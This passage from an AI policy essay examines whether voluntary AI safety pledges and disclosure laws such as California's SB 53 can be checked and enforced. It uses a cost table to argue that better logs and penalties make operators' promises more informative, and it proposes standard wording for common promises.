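The study is good evidence of how much the companies disclosed, but much weaker evidence of how they behaved. The researchers could count only what was public, and companies have good reasons to keep security measures quiet, so a company that scored zero here may still have protected its weights. A high score doesn't show that a company behaved well, either. OpenAI led the ranking in 2025 and now has to answer California's claim that its public statements about safeguards were misleading.

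Pledges to publish something by a certain date are easier to check, because anyone can search the web for the document. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more joined later. In the 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks, so at least eight of the twenty that made the promise had not published one.

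Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the latest pledge, an accord with President Trump, on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (September 2026). The auditors are an improvement on the pledges of 2023, which left checking to outsiders who could see only public information. But the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", so nobody can sue a company under it for ignoring its auditor's findings.

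A voluntary pledge can still have some legal effect. If one of the six companies tells customers that it complies with the accord when it doesn't, that statement may be deceptive under section 5 or a state law.

### Would operators promise less?

If a company can be sued for breaking a promise but not for staying silent, a sensible lawyer will advise it to say less. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had published a framework with specific conditions. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but this is weak evidence that legal risk leads companies to promise less, because Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. Many of the developers in the AI Agent Index had published almost nothing even without legal pressure to say less.

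A calculation shows when the objection holds. Say a precise promise brings an operator $200,000 a year in extra business. A careless operator has a 10% chance of breaking it each year, and a careful one has a 1% chance. The promise's expected annual cost is the chance of a breach, times the chance that somebody proves it, times the cost of a proven breach.

| | Careless operator | Careful operator |
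|---|---|---|
| Breach proved half the time, at a cost of $1 million | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Breach proved 90% of the time, at a cost of $10 million | $900,000 | $90,000 |

In the first row, both operators gain by making the promise, so a client learns little from it. In the second, only the careful operator promises, so a client learns more. Better logs and higher penalties can therefore be worth having even if they lead some operators to stop making promises.

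This reply depends on clients noticing how a promise is worded. If they are just as impressed by a vague promise such as "humans stay in control of our communications", the careful operator can make the same promise as the other operator, keep the $200,000 and avoid most of the $90,000 risk.

Legislators can respond by requiring a minimum of content. SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks explaining how they assess risk thresholds and apply safeguards, but it doesn't set how demanding those frameworks must be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the duty as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A similar law for deployers could require every operator to state whether a person approves external messages, with "no" as an acceptable answer. SB 53 also protects good-faith statements that were reasonable when made, which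 should reassure companies that make honest mistakes.

Companies may challenge such laws in court. In December 2025, xAI sued to block another California law, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A rule about approving emails would reveal much less, so the trade-secrets argument would be weaker.

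Standard wording for common promises would deal with vagueness more directly. An industry body or regulator could write one precise version of each, including its definitions, the records needed and the rule for deciding whether it was kept. Zhao has already worked out the evidence for six common claims, though without proposing a standard. An operator would choose from the list and fill in its agents and dates. It could no longer escape a promise by reinterpreting its own wording, and clients could compare operators without hiring a lawyer. Clients could also see which promises an operator had left out and ask about them.
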